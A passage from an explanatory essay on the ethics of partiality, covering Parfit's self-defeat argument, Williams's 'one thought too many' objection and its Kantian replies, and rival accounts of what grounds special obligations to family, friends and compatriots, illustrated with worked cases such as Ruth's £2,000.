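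If she is an orphan, or her parents are destitute, she benefits much less from the arrangement. Scanlon can partly answer this objection because he also accepts a principle of rescue, which requires people to prevent something very bad when they can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. He thinks friendship itself has limits of this kind. He remarks that a friend who was willing to steal a kidney for you would be unnerving, since it would suggest that only your friendship was keeping your kidneys safe.

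Scanlon's test has no multiplier, so a parent can't use it to decide whether 5 years against 8 is close enough. It does explain why the answer might change at 5 against 50, when the stranger's child would have a far stronger objection and the parents' objection would be much the same.

### Two parents, each with a dose

The theories so far begin with equal concern and conclude by approving of partiality. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) argued conversely that people who begin with partial aims can have reason to stop favouring their own.

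Suppose that parents A and B each own a dose. Each can give their own child 5 years or the other's child 8, and they cannot communicate. The results are:

| | B favours own child | B helps A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A favours own child** | A's child 5, B's child 5 | A's child 13, B's child 0 |
| **A helps B's child** | A's child 0, B's child 13 | A's child 8, B's child 8 |

A's child gains 5 more years if A keeps the dose at home, whatever B does, and the same is true of B and B's child. If both parents keep their doses at home, each child gets 5 years, when each could have had 8. Hammerton (2020) explains in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* that a theory is, in Parfit's term, directly collectively self-defeating if everyone who successfully follows it thereby achieves their theory-given aims less well than if nobody had followed it.

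Parents who give their own children only slightly more weight avoid the problem. Below a threshold of 1.6, the same as in the single-dose case, each parent helps the other's child without needing an agreement. Above it, they still face the problem.

Consequentialists can't defeat their aims in this way, because they all share the same aim. Parfit thought that a world of people motivated *only* by the general good would probably go worse, since they would lose the strong attachments on which much happiness depends. But a consequentialist can respond, as Railton does, by encouraging other motives. Adams (1989) reports Parfit's conclusion that, of the theories he compared, only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms" by being self-defeating.

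It isn't obvious how damaging this is. Self-interested people also do badly in such dilemmas, and Parfit did not think this refuted the view that it is rational for each person to pursue their own interests. He held morality to a different standard because he thought a moral theory should work as a collective code, which some partialists would question. He also proposed a revision that stops well short of consequentialism. As Hammerton explains, when favouring one's own is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do whatever better achieves each person's aims, and each person should do their part if enough others will do theirs. In the case of the two doses, A should help B's child if B will help A's. Several critics have replied that common-sense morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent the problem, and Hammerton notes that Parfit made them a significant concession in 1986.

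Even if Parfit is right, his repair does not make parents weigh both children equally. A parent who accepts it cooperates because her own child then gets 8 years instead of 5, and she may go back to favouring her child if the other parent won't cooperate. A parent who weighed both children equally would help the other parent's child regardless. If the other parent kept their dose, her own child would get nothing and the other child would get 13 years, but she would still prefer this to 5 years each because the total would be 13 years instead of 10.

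### Friendship with a condition attached

Many critics doubt that Railton has removed Juan's alienation. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton changed Juan's motives when the problem lies in the governing conditions of his relationships, which are roughly what he would require to begin, continue or end them. A colleague might sincerely enjoy having lunch with you but stop coming if you could no longer help his career. Few people would call him a close friend, even if he never thought about his career over lunch. Juan's feelings for Linda are also sincere, but he would leave her if their marriage no longer fitted into the life that did most good.

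Railton had already replied to a simpler version of this objection. He says that nearly all commitments are conditional on something, and that "strength is not the same as structure". If a commitment to a person for their own sake had to override everything else, nobody could have such a commitment to both a spouse and a child, because the two commitments can conflict. He adds that the conditions on Juan's love come from his moral character, and people often love each other partly for their characters.

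This shows that a friendship can be conditional without being spoiled. Cocking and Oakley are concerned with what the condition is, and Railton himself allows, when he discusses hedonism, that this probably matters. People do end friendships over cruelty or betrayal, but then they are responding to what the friend has done. Linda, by contrast, could lose Juan because the needs of people she has never met have changed.

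How much this should worry Linda depends on how readily Juan would leave. She has good reason to feel insecure if he would do so for any slight improvement in the world. But if he would leave only to prevent a catastrophe, his love is no more conditional than that of many people who have never heard of consequentialism. Railton can say that the best character would be a sturdy one, and the extra visit shows that Juan doesn't reconsider his commitment every time he could do more good elsewhere. But the sturdier his devotion becomes, the less the counterfactual condition affects how he lives, and Railton accepts that even committed consequentialists will not strictly satisfy it. So Railton seems able to give Linda a husband she can rely on, but only by making Juan a less faithful consequentialist.

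### Useful beliefs and true ones

Another complaint is that all these theories give the wrong kind of reason. A parent looks after her daughter because the girl is her daughter, and facts about dental appointments, crowd control or the effort moral education takes seem irrelevant. If the complaint is about motives, Juan's example is a fair answer, since he doesn't act on the impartial justification. (Bernard Williams made a related objection, that such a justification gives a person "one thought too many".) But the complaint can also be about what *makes* it right to favour one's child, and changing the parent's motives doesn't answer that.

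Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people adopt Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton thinks the theory would still be true, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether it is good to accept it. The distinction is sensible, but it also applies to a parent, who might believe that her child has a special claim on her which doesn't depend on the general good. Railton can welcome this belief for its effects, but he can't treat its usefulness as evidence that it's true, and his theory implies that it's false.

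Hooker and Scanlon can come closer to what the parent believes. On their theories she does owe her child special care, and the impartial argument explains why. Her duty is like the value of a ten-pound note, which is real even though it depends on an arrangement that suits everybody. The partialist thinks instead that the relationship directly creates the child's claim on the parent, and that a good social arrangement recognises it.

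### When the stranger would gain more

In family life it is usually hard to tell whether favouring one's own family reduces the total good. Michael Smith (2009) removes this uncertainty with an example in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. He believes that the stranger would buy something slightly more beneficial, and that the consequences are otherwise identical. He gives it to his child. Bloggs can't appeal to Jackson's argument, since he isn't ignorant of anything relevant, and his choice shows that he cares more about his child.

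Some philosophers defend Bloggs by letting each person rank outcomes differently, so that a benefit to his child makes an outcome better *relative to him*. This keeps the idea that people should produce the best outcome, but the ranking contains the partiality that impartialists were trying to justify. Parfit instead keeps an impartial ranking and excuses the parent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes Clare, who gives her child a small benefit instead of giving a stranger a much larger one. He argues that, on the consequentialist view, she acts wrongly but blamelessly, because she acts on love that it would be wrong for her to lose.

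If the figures of 5 and 8 years are certain, the parent with one dose is in the same position as Bloggs. Railton and Jackson would have to say that the right act is to give the dose away, while Hooker and Scanlon could permit the parent to keep it, though all four start from impartial foundations. An impartialist judge and a partialist judge could reach the same verdicts on most bedtime stories, birthday presents and hospital visits. To tell them apart, one has to look at cases like Bloggs's or ask what would change their minds.

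If there were good evidence that public nurseries raised happier children than parents did, that the children didn't miss their parents, and that nobody else was worse off, an impartialist who approved of parental favouritism for its results would have to reconsider. A partialist might well agree to the nursery but still think a parent who never visited had let their child down.

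## Williams's objection that impartial justification is one thought too many

Hooker or Scanlon can give a husband impartial reasons why he may put his wife before a stranger. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought something had already gone wrong if the husband needed this permission. He made the objection in about a page of *Persons, Character and Morality*, an essay collected in *Moral Luck* (1981), using an example from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried.

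Fried's rescuer can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it would be absurd to make him toss a coin, but that saving his wife still needed some defence against a charge of unfairness to the stranger. As Callcut (2005) explains in *Tough Love*, Fried argued that the rescuer may act on a partial reason because no impartial reason favours either victim. He treated the accident as a kind of lottery, since the person on deck could just as easily have been the stranger's spouse. He was more willing to demand impartiality from a ship's captain or another official.

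The lottery does little to make the husband's choice fair. Lotteries are fair because everybody in them has a chance of winning, and a stranger who is unmarried and travelling alone never had one. Williams also thought the lottery too weak to restore fairness, but he was more interested in Fried's feeling that the choice needed justifying at all. Theories that justify it end up with a principle that it is at least permissible, in situations of this kind, to save one's wife. Williams objected that this gives the husband "one thought too many". His wife might hope that his motivating thought, fully spelled out, would be that she is his wife, but on these theories it would also include the thought that husbands may save their wives in such situations.

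### Ground projects and integrity

The husband's marriage is likely to be what Williams called a ground project. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), explains that people identify deeply with these projects, which give them a reason to go on living at all. Most desires don't give them such a reason. A man who expects to be alive tomorrow wants lunch tomorrow, but lunch isn't why he wants to live. He may want to live so that he can grow old with his wife or see his country become independent. A ground project needn't be selfish, and somebody might even die for one.

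Williams used "integrity" to mean, roughly, acting from the commitments that make a person who they are. He had argued in 1973 that utilitarianism leaves no room for this. In one of his examples, George, an out-of-work chemist with a family to support, could have a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more enthusiastically, so a utilitarian would probably tell him to take it. Williams thought it absurd to expect someone like George to "just step aside" from his own project when the "sums come in from the utility network". Adrian Piper, who quotes these phrases in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, connects them with the drowning wife, because acting on the sums alienates a person from his own convictions in the way that caring for his wife because moral principle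 approves alienates him from her.

Williams directs this complaint at Kantians too, although they also refuse to sacrifice one person's commitments for a larger total. His essay opens by observing that much of the most interesting recent moral philosophy, including that of Rawls and Nagel, was Kantian in inspiration, and he thought that Fried kept moving away from this outlook and then returning to it. In Williams's view, Kantian and utilitarian theories both describe a moral agent who acts on general principles, regardless of who the people around him are. *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a university handout, gives the example of someone who must help his sister on a principle that never mentions that she is his sister.

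Williams accepted that Kantian principles, such as "Husbands may save their wives," can make room for family ties. He objected that the wife's claim on her husband then depends on a rule about husbands and wives.

### While his wife is drowning

Perhaps the extra thought is just badly timed. A man who stands on deck working out what morality permits is wasting seconds, and his wife would have reason to feel hurt if she found out. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes the philosopher Troy Jollimore, who thinks the husband should find his wife's danger so important that it "simply drives everything else from his mind". Raja Halwani replies that this "sounds terrible". A husband should certainly act because his wife is drowning, but it doesn't follow that this thought should drive out every other thought.

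Nearly every impartialist can agree that the husband shouldn't be thinking about permissibility during the emergency. Railton's distinction between how a person chooses and what makes the choice right allows for this, and rule consequentialists and contractualists can say much the same. So if Williams objected only to the timing of the thought, he made a good point about psychology that doesn't refute these theories.

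The phrase "fully spelled out" suggests that Williams's objection covers more than the husband's conscious thoughts. A woman running for a train may not be thinking about her job interview, but the interview is still part of the full explanation of why she is running. Williams objected that permissibility would likewise be part of the husband's full motive, even if the husband never thought about it on deck.

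Barbara Herman, an American Kantian, replied that a sense of duty can influence people without being their reason for acting. In a 1981 paper she imagined someone who sees a stranger late at night, struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. A kind person's first impulse is to help, whether the stranger is a curator or a thief, so a kind person also needs to be ready to stop if helping would be wrong. Herman calls this readiness a limiting condition. Two years later she used the idea to answer Williams. Love can be the husband's whole reason for diving in, while his sense of duty would stop him only if the rescue were wrong. Marcia Baron defended a similar view in 1984, arguing that a sense of duty mainly guides how a person lives over the years and doesn't have to prompt each act. She later added that critics of impartiality often confuse an impartial test for moral rules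 with a demand for impartiality in everyday life.

Callcut suggests that Williams could press the Kantians on whether a conscientious man should at least check that he may leave the stranger to drown. If he doesn't, it is unclear what the stranger's life means to him. Herman has a plausible answer. She thinks that a moral upbringing teaches people to notice when a situation calls for moral thought, so they needn't inspect every action. An experienced driver who isn't thinking about pedestrians on an empty road isn't careless about them. Similarly, a husband who has learned what he owes to strangers can dive in without reflection, but will still hesitate if he sees someone else clinging to the rope he is about to grab.

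### When nobody is in danger

Suppose the husband is safely at home, wondering what he would do if his wife and a stranger fell into the sea. In "One Thought Too Many", published in *Themes from the Ethics of Bernard Williams* (2012), Susan Wolf argues that the extra thought is still one too many. The husband is in no hurry, so bad timing can't be what is wrong with it. Wolf disagrees with Herman about how a good person orders his commitments. Herman's husband always puts morality first, and acts on his love only as far as morality allows. Even if he never has to choose between them, Wolf doesn't think a good person needs to rank morality above love in this way.

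Callcut agrees that building such a condition into love is neither realistic nor attractive. He imagines that the husband is the ship's captain and that a group of strangers is also in the water, near enough to rescue. A captain should treat his passengers equally, so Callcut thinks it would be wrong, at least on the face of it, for the captain to save his wife instead of the group. But Callcut doesn't find it obvious that a man who deeply loves his wife can abandon her, or that he should.

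This example changes both the man's job and the number of strangers. To isolate the effect of the number, suppose he is an ordinary passenger. If he saves his wife instead of one stranger, few people will ask him to explain himself. If he saves her instead of five, many will still sympathise. If he leaves fifty people in a sinking lifeboat to save her, they may say they understand without approving. Anyone who thinks he should save the strangers once there are enough of them thinks there is some limit to what he should do for love.

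The limit can also appear when there is only one stranger. Suppose the wife will survive only if her husband pulls a life jacket off the stranger, who will then drown. Most people who would let him rescue his wife in Fried's case would be appalled if he took the jacket. Adding up the interests at stake with equal weights can't explain this, because one person lives and one dies in both cases. A Kantian can explain it, since the husband would be killing the stranger to get what he wants. A defender of Herman can then say that every decent husband has a limit of this kind, and that he had it in Fried's case too, though he could save his wife there without crossing it.

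This is a good argument against a love that drives out every other thought. It works less well against Wolf, because people can have limits on what they will do for love without ranking morality above it. As Thomas explains, Williams himself thought that people show their character partly in what never occurs to them to do, and in what they cannot knowingly do. The husband might find that he cannot take the jacket because a terrified man is wearing it. He needn't have asked whether taking it is permissible, or have any general policy of putting morality first.

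Wolf's view differs from Herman's in cases where someone knows that helping a loved one would be wrong. In a 1992 essay, Wolf described a mother whose son has committed a crime. If she hides him from the police, an innocent man will go to prison. Wolf grants that impartial morality would condemn hiding him, but she doubts that this must settle what the mother does, and here a Kantian has to disagree. *The Variety of Values*, a review of Wolf's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives one of her reasons. If morality overrides everything else, people lose the freedom to live lives they find good and rewarding, and become less inclined to do what it requires. That may be true, but the innocent man would also like to live such a life, and Wolf can't deny that he has a serious complaint, even if she sympathises with the mother.

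If Wolf is right, an admirable person need not care about moral permission above everything else. An impartialist can accept this claim, because it leaves open what makes an act right or wrong. Wolf herself is a moderate impartialist about morality. But the claim is a serious problem for Kantians who think that a good person's commitment to morality is unconditional. Railton would also have to give up the condition he places on Juan's love.

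J. David Velleman, another Kantian, denies that love and morality conflict. He thinks that love, like respect, is a response to the rational nature that all people share. When we love someone, the way he wears his hat or sips his tea makes us see his value as a person, and our emotional defences drop. But the stranger has the same value, so love gives the husband no reason to prefer his wife. Velleman agrees that he should save her, but says that the reasons "have nothing essentially to do with love" and include the couple's mutual commitments and dependence. Callcut treats this as a reductio of Velleman's theory, since the obvious reason to save her is that he loves her. Velleman has a point about commitments, since a husband who had fallen out of love would still have a strong reason to save his wife. But this shows only that love isn't his sole possible reason.

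### A rescue that needs no permission

Williams probably wanted a stronger conclusion than Wolf's, one that an impartialist can't accept. He wrote that "some situations lie beyond justifications", which suggests that the rescue needs no impartial justification at all, not even one that the husband never considers.

Thomas finds a similar idea in Williams's later criticism of Nagel. Nagel asks people to step back from their own desires and see themselves as one person among many. They may then give themselves permission to care specially about their own lives, but Williams thought that anyone who needs this permission has already gone wrong. He accepted that people can step back, and that when they are trying to find out what is true, they should take other people's conclusions seriously because everyone is investigating the same world. But a person deciding what to do is deciding what *she*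 will do, and her own desires will help to bring that about. Williams saw nothing in reflection itself that obliges her to harmonize her decision with everyone else's.

This is a good reply to philosophers who hope to derive impartial morality from rationality alone, but contractualists need not share that hope. They can grant that the husband would not be irrational to ignore the stranger and still think he should be able to defend his conduct on terms the stranger could not reasonably reject.

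Williams also argued from ground projects, the commitments that give people a reason to go on living. Morality can matter only to people who have such a reason. Deep attachments help to provide it, and they sometimes conflict with the impartial view. Williams concluded that a life with any substance can't give the impartial view supreme importance.

But when one thing depends on another, it can still take priority if the two conflict. Nobody can keep promises for long without eating, yet a promise can be a good reason to miss lunch. Williams also admitted that most people have several ground projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them. The stranger has ground projects too. If equal weighing would make a meaningful life impossible, everybody has a reason to object to it, and that kind of reason supports partiality in Scanlon's theory. Williams could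 answer that this justification is also one thought too many, but he would then need a different argument to show that the husband can do without it.

Partialists should also be cautious about using Williams's wider theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory, so he wasn't offering a rule that wives come first. He also held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Thomas describes Williams's example of Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Britten opera, whose military family insist that he has a reason to join the army. Owen disagrees, and Williams says the family are bluffing. A husband could say the same of philosophers who tell him to weigh the stranger equally. But this reply also works against partial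 claims, such as the Wingraves' appeal to family tradition. A husband who felt nothing for his wife could call her claim on him a bluff too, though most partialists think she would still have that claim.

Some recent work puts less weight on the rescue case. In 2018 Nicholas Smyth argued that Williams was mainly asking how a moral theory could fit into a recognisably human life, and that Kantians miss this when they reply by describing what a rescuer may think. He concludes that they also have trouble explaining why morality has authority over us. Smyth's reading is probably closer to what Williams had in mind, but it makes the example of the drowning wife less useful as evidence, because her hopes about her husband's motives don't tell us much about where morality gets its authority.

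### The husband and the person who judges him

The husband is a participant in the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who define morality through an ideal judge usually make that judge an observer. Adam Smith, for instance, described a third person with no particular connection to either side. Suppose such an observer sits on an inquiry into the accident, and the stranger's sister asks the observer whether the husband did wrong.

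She has to consider whether it is permissible to save one's wife, because that is what the sister wants to know. The thought doesn't make her unloving, since she had no relationship with either victim. If Williams was complaining about what husbands think in emergencies, or about how they rank their commitments, his complaint doesn't apply to her. If she criticised the husband for diving in without checking that he was allowed to, she would be demanding from him a thought that belongs to her own role. But she can think that impartial reasons justify what he did without wishing that he had thought of them.

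The objection does apply to the judge if the rescue needs no impartial justification from anyone. Williams said that the husband's explanation, that it was his wife, should silence comment, and the comments would come from other people. A judge who heard this explanation and still looked for an impartial principle behind it would be making a mistake, even if she found one and cleared the husband. But it is hard to see why his explanation should silence the sister, who lost her brother because of his choice.

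## What grounds obligations to family, friends and compatriots

If "she is my wife" is a good answer to the stranger's sister, something about marriage must make it one, because "she has the same birthday as me" would not be a good answer. Partialists need to say what this is, and so do the many impartialists who believe in special obligations and think impartial principles can explain them.

These duties to particular people can be unusually strong. Lange gives the example of a parent who might have to risk death to save their own child from a river, but need not take the same risk for a stranger. One might have to help a sister rather than a stranger whose need is more urgent. It might even be permissible to harm a third person to get the sister something she badly needs, when doing this for a stranger would be wrong.

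Suppose Ruth has £2,000 to spare and hears from four people who each need that sum for the same operation. They are the mother who raised her, a friend of twenty years, a brother she hasn't spoken to since they were teenagers, and a fellow citizen she has never met. A charity could spend the money on a stranger abroad who would benefit slightly more. If Ruth weighs everyone's interests equally, she will give it to the charity. Philosophers disagree about which of the four she would then have failed.

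### Promises and other undertakings

On the simplest account, Ruth owes people special help only if she has agreed to give it. This account respects her freedom. The worry behind it is that it seems unreasonable to burden people with duties they never chose. Samuel Scheffler, who set out this worry without endorsing it, called it the voluntarist objection to special obligations.

The voluntarist account works best for friends. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) describe commitments to friends as tacit, so even if Ruth never promised her friend anything like £2,000, their twenty years of relying on each other could amount to a commitment. McNaughton and Rawling add that people don't acquire commitments to their parents voluntarily. A strict voluntarist therefore has to say that Ruth owes her mother nothing special, or find some later act that counts as consent.

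Most people would rather reject the account than accept this. They can also question the worry behind it, that unchosen duties are unreasonable. The duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond is reasonable even though nobody consents to it. The voluntarist needs to argue that special obligations are too demanding to impose on people without their agreement, which is more plausible for a duty to nurse a parent for ten years than for a duty to phone on Sundays.

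Promises don't seem to explain how much weight each person should get, either. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, imagines that Xander has two cars and has promised to lend one to his wife and one to his building contractor. Both have essential meetings the next day, fifty miles away in opposite directions. Then somebody steals one of the cars. Xander's promise to his wife excuses him from lending the contractor the remaining car, but his promise to the contractor wouldn't excuse him from lending it to his wife. He made both of them the same promise, so Brogaard concludes that the marriage gives his wife's claim its extra weight.

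A voluntarist could reply that a wedding vow is a promise too, and a much bigger one. Hooker and Scanlon can also accommodate Brogaard's example, since they can defend a rule that lets people favour their spouses when other things are equal. The example is more of a problem for philosophers who try to derive special obligations entirely from ordinary duties that people could owe to anyone.

### Gratitude and vulnerability

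These philosophers are known as reductionists. Besides promises, they appeal to gratitude, to a general duty of beneficence, and to the duty to protect people who are especially vulnerable to one's actions. Robert Goodin made vulnerability central in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985).

Small children are the best case for Goodin's approach. A baby depends almost completely on the adults looking after it, which explains why adoptive parents have the same duties as biological ones. Vulnerability also explains some of what couples owe each other. As Brogaard notes, partners know each other's fears and failures, so they can hurt each other in ways strangers can't, and partialists and impartialists agree that this creates duties of loyalty and trust.

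Ruth's mother has a claim to gratitude, and perhaps one based on vulnerability if nobody else will pay. But a benefactor who had spent as much on Ruth's upbringing without ever meeting her might have an equal claim to gratitude, and her mother would probably be insulted if Ruth sent a cheque to settle the debt. Ruth's obligation to her friend is harder to explain. Suppose they have always helped each other about equally, and he could borrow the money elsewhere. He is neither her benefactor nor especially dependent on her, while the stranger abroad may be desperate. Reductionists can say that Ruth owes her friend less than she thinks, but a theory of special obligations ought to give a better account of friendship.

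### Projects

On the projects view, Williams's ground projects justify partiality. This view explains well why partiality is permitted. If Ruth has spent years setting up a small theatre with her friend, it is easy to see why she may put money into it even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

The view has trouble explaining duties. Lange points out that someone whose project is playing the drums does nothing wrong by giving them up, whereas a father who loses interest in his daughter still has to look after her. Sarah Stroud has suggested that friends and families have *joint* projects, which one member can't simply abandon. This helps with the case of Ruth's friend, but less with that of a newborn baby, who hasn't yet joined any project.

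A related view has the opposite problem, because it implies duties where there should be none. Christine Korsgaard derives special obligations from "practical identities", the descriptions under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Brogaard objects with the example of Lucy, whose partner, Rick, is verbally abusive and doesn't care about her. Lucy values herself as Rick's partner, but he doesn't value himself as hers. Korsgaard's view seems to imply that Lucy owes Rick loyalty and forgiveness while he owes her neither.

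### Relationships

Scheffler and Niko Kolodny look instead at the relationship itself. Scheffler's argument, applied to Ruth's friend, goes roughly like this:

1. Ruth values the friendship for its own sake, and not just for the company or the favours.
2. Valuing a friendship in this way partly consists in seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that one wouldn't otherwise have.
3. If Ruth has good reason to value this friendship, then she also has good reason to treat his needs in this way.

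The second step is persuasive. If a man said he treasured his friends but never saw their troubles as more his concern than a stranger's, we would doubt that he understood what it means to treasure a friend. The third step rules out Lucy's duty to Rick, since she has no good reason to value the relationship as it is.

Ruth's brother is a harder case. He and Ruth shared a bedroom for ten years but have had no contact for thirty. He may still have some claim on her if their relationship includes their whole history, but there is hardly anything left to value if it consists only of what they do for each other now. John Cottingham would probably find this too complicated. In a passage that Brogaard quotes, he says he would base his preference for his child in a fire "simply on the fact that she is my daughter", and Ruth could give the same kind of reason for favouring her brother.

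Jeske (2024), in *The scope and limits of partiality*, argues that people have fundamental reasons to care for their intimates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take this approach don't think these reasons need to rest on the value of the relationship, or on anything else. Ruth therefore doesn't have to show that her friendship is a good one before her friend's illness can give her a reason to help. The drawback is that if someone asks *why* intimacy matters and a shared birthday doesn't, there is not much more to say. (A defender can reply that every theory has to stop somewhere. Sidgwick stopped at the axiom that one person's good matters as much as another's.)

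The encyclopedia presents Jeske's book as the latest defence of the relationships view against its rivals. But Jeske thinks we also have fundamental reasons to care for anyone in need, so our special reasons don't by themselves justify the partiality we actually practise. For example, Ruth has a reason to pay for her friend's operation, but she also has a reason to pay for the stranger's.

### The person, and not the relationship

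When Ruth hears that her friend is ill, she thinks about him, not about their friendship. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, takes this as evidence about where her reasons come from. Lange quotes his remark that it "would be depressing" if people were systematically wrong about their reasons when they act out of special concern for those they love. On Keller's individuals view, Ruth's reason to help is a fact about her friend, such as his pain or his value as a person. Their relationship is only an "enabler", a background condition that allows this fact to be a reason for *her*. Similarly, a lifeguard's reason for diving in is that somebody is drowning, but this couldn't be a reason for her to dive in if she couldn't swim.

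This view is attractive to anyone who believes that people matter equally. Keller holds that Ruth's friend and the stranger abroad can have the same value, even though that value requires different things of people who stand in different relationships to them.

Erroll Lord, whose theory in *Justifying Partiality* (2016) also uses enablers, objects that Keller's view seems to explain partiality away. If we have reasons to help someone only when we have a relationship with them, then strangers' needs give us no reasons, and there are no competing reasons for our friends' needs to take priority over. In the medicine case, the parent would have a reason to secure 5 years for their own child but none to secure 8, or even 80, for the stranger's child. Keller can answer that strangers' needs give us weaker reasons, but he then has to explain why they are weaker. The obvious explanation is that a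 relationship strengthens reasons as well as enabling them, and several philosophers now hold mixed views of this kind.

The relationships view can also accommodate Keller's point about what Ruth is thinking. Kolodny argues that someone who values a relationship can still focus on the other person, much as someone who loves a piece of music focuses on the notes rather than on their love of it.

### Only where there is love

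Brogaard agrees that relationships create duties, but thinks that most descriptions of them are too broad. She imagines that Felix has agreed to give a lecture and pulls out because his mother is in hospital. The organisers will normally excuse him, but not if she is there for her quarterly Botox injections or has a restraining order against him. So what excuses him must be that his visit would do her good and that this really matters to him, not simply that she is his mother and is in hospital.

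She concludes that only loving relationships create special obligations that don't derive from general ones. Two adults have such a relationship if each has a strong and lasting desire to promote the other's interests and respect the other's deepest values, and regards the other as irreplaceable. Love comes in degrees, so someone who skips a close friend's book signing to watch television breaks a duty but may still be a real friend. If one of them is a small child, only the adult needs to have these desires.

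This deals well with Lucy, who owes Rick nothing special because he doesn't love her. But it gives the wrong result for a father who has never loved his baby. He seems to owe the baby at least as much as a loving father does, and it would be strange if being cold left him with one duty fewer. Brogaard can say that he still has a general duty to look after a child who depends on him, as a babysitter would. That is surely true, but then Brogaard has to use the reductionist's explanation for the children who most need a special claim on their parents.

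The table shows whether each account gives the four people a special claim on Ruth's money.

| Account | Mother | Friend | Estranged brother | Fellow citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertakings | Only if Ruth has agreed to help her | Yes, if friendship is a tacit commitment | No | Only if citizenship is a kind of agreement |
| Gratitude and vulnerability | Yes | Only for past help or present dependence | Only for past help or present dependence | Perhaps, through shared institutions |
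| Projects | Ruth may favour her, but it is unclear that she must | Yes, if they have a joint project | No | Only if the country is one of Ruth's projects |
| Valuable relationships | Yes, if theirs is worth valuing | Yes | Depends on how much history counts | Disputed |
| Basic reasons of intimacy | Yes, if they are close | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Individuals | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether being siblings is enough | Unclear |
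| Love | Yes, if it is mutual | Yes | No | No |

Almost every account supports an obligation to the friend, so his case does little to show which account is right. The brother's case is a better test. Many people in Ruth's position would feel that they ought at least to reply to his letter, even if they didn't like him. If they are right, love and intimacy can't be the only grounds for such obligations. But the feeling might come from habit, or from memories of a time when the siblings were close.

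### Fellow citizens

Arneson observes that most people think parents and friends ought to favour their own, but that people disagree about whether the same is true of wider ties such as nationality. Ruth has never met her fellow citizen, and the stranger abroad would benefit more.

In the 1988 article *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin pointed out that states treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. A government may conscript its citizens and make them pay for its roads, but it may not do this to people in other countries. Giving compatriots' interests more weight couldn't explain both these burdens and the benefits that citizens receive. Goodin proposed that special duties to compatriots are general duties divided up for convenience. If every swimmer on a crowded beach tried to save a drowning man, they would get in each other's way, so we appoint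 a lifeguard. States are similarly appointed to look after the people in their own territories.

The model resembles Jackson's police officers with their sectors. It implies that if a state can't or won't protect its people, the duty to protect them falls back on the rest of the world, just as everyone else on the beach has to act if a lifeguard faints. Goodin applied this to refugees. The same reasoning covers the stranger abroad if her government has no health service, and in that case Ruth has no special reason to put her fellow citizen first.

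David Miller thinks that this leaves out what nationality means to people. In *On Nationality* (1995), he describes a nation as a community whose members recognise one another as belonging together, share a history and a public culture, and act together. He thinks this relationship is valuable for its own sake and creates obligations directly, as friendship does. Miller accepts that everyone has basic rights that other countries must respect, but he thinks we owe more to compatriots once we have respected those rights. His best evidence is the welfare state, which requires people to pay large sums to help strangers. People may support it more willingly when they see those strangers as their own people.

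That evidence is also consistent with Goodin's view, because a sense of nationality could help in running a fair society without creating obligations. A relationship among sixty million people, most of whom have never met, is also not much like Ruth's friendship. Miller accepts that nations rest partly on myths about their past, but most people would be worried if a friendship rested on similar myths.

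Alasdair MacIntyre made a more radical claim in his 1984 lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* He argued that people learn morality as the way of life of a particular community, find its goods there, and need that community's support to keep behaving well. In his view, someone who judged their own country with complete neutrality would cut themselves off from what made them able to judge at all. He held that a patriot may criticise the government but must treat the nation itself, as a continuing project, as beyond question.

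MacIntyre may be right about how people learn morality, and cosmopolitans, who think national borders have no deep moral importance, can accept this. Children learn arithmetic from a particular teacher and then use it to count things the teacher never saw. They can likewise learn about cruelty in one village and recognise it in another, or later in their own. MacIntyre himself conceded that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger, because it puts something beyond criticism. Charles Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that anyone concerned with the institutions that shape people's life chances has good reason to look beyond a single state.

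*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* suggests that partiality to compatriots is genuine but applies only in certain contexts or to certain goods, which may offer a compromise. Teachers, for instance, owe their students comments on their essays but not help with the rent. This view fits common judgments fairly well. Most people think a government may spend more on its own citizens' hospitals than on foreign ones, but far fewer think a passer-by who sees two people drowning should consider their nationality when deciding whom to save. On this view, Ruth may owe her fellow citizen support for a public health service, given through her taxes, but not her savings.

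### More for those who already have more

Scheffler also stated an objection on behalf of people left out of special relationships. Lange illustrates it with a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe each other only general duties. A and B then become friends. They now enjoy the friendship and also have special claims on each other, while C has neither. When A can help only B or C, C will lose out.

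Suppose B and C both need help every week, and A has time to help only one of them. If A chooses by tossing a coin, C can expect A's help in about 26 weeks of the year. After A and B become friends, A helps B every week and C gets no help from A.

One answer is that A still owes C everything he owed her before, and has taken on an extra duty to B. This describes A's duties correctly, but it wouldn't console C, who has gone from 26 weeks to zero. A more convincing answer is that C can make friends too. If everyone has friends and relatives who can help, each person loses some claims on strangers and gains stronger claims on a few people. The objection remains serious for people who have nobody, or whose friends are as poor as they are. It is most serious in the case of compatriots, because citizens of rich countries have special claims on other rich people.

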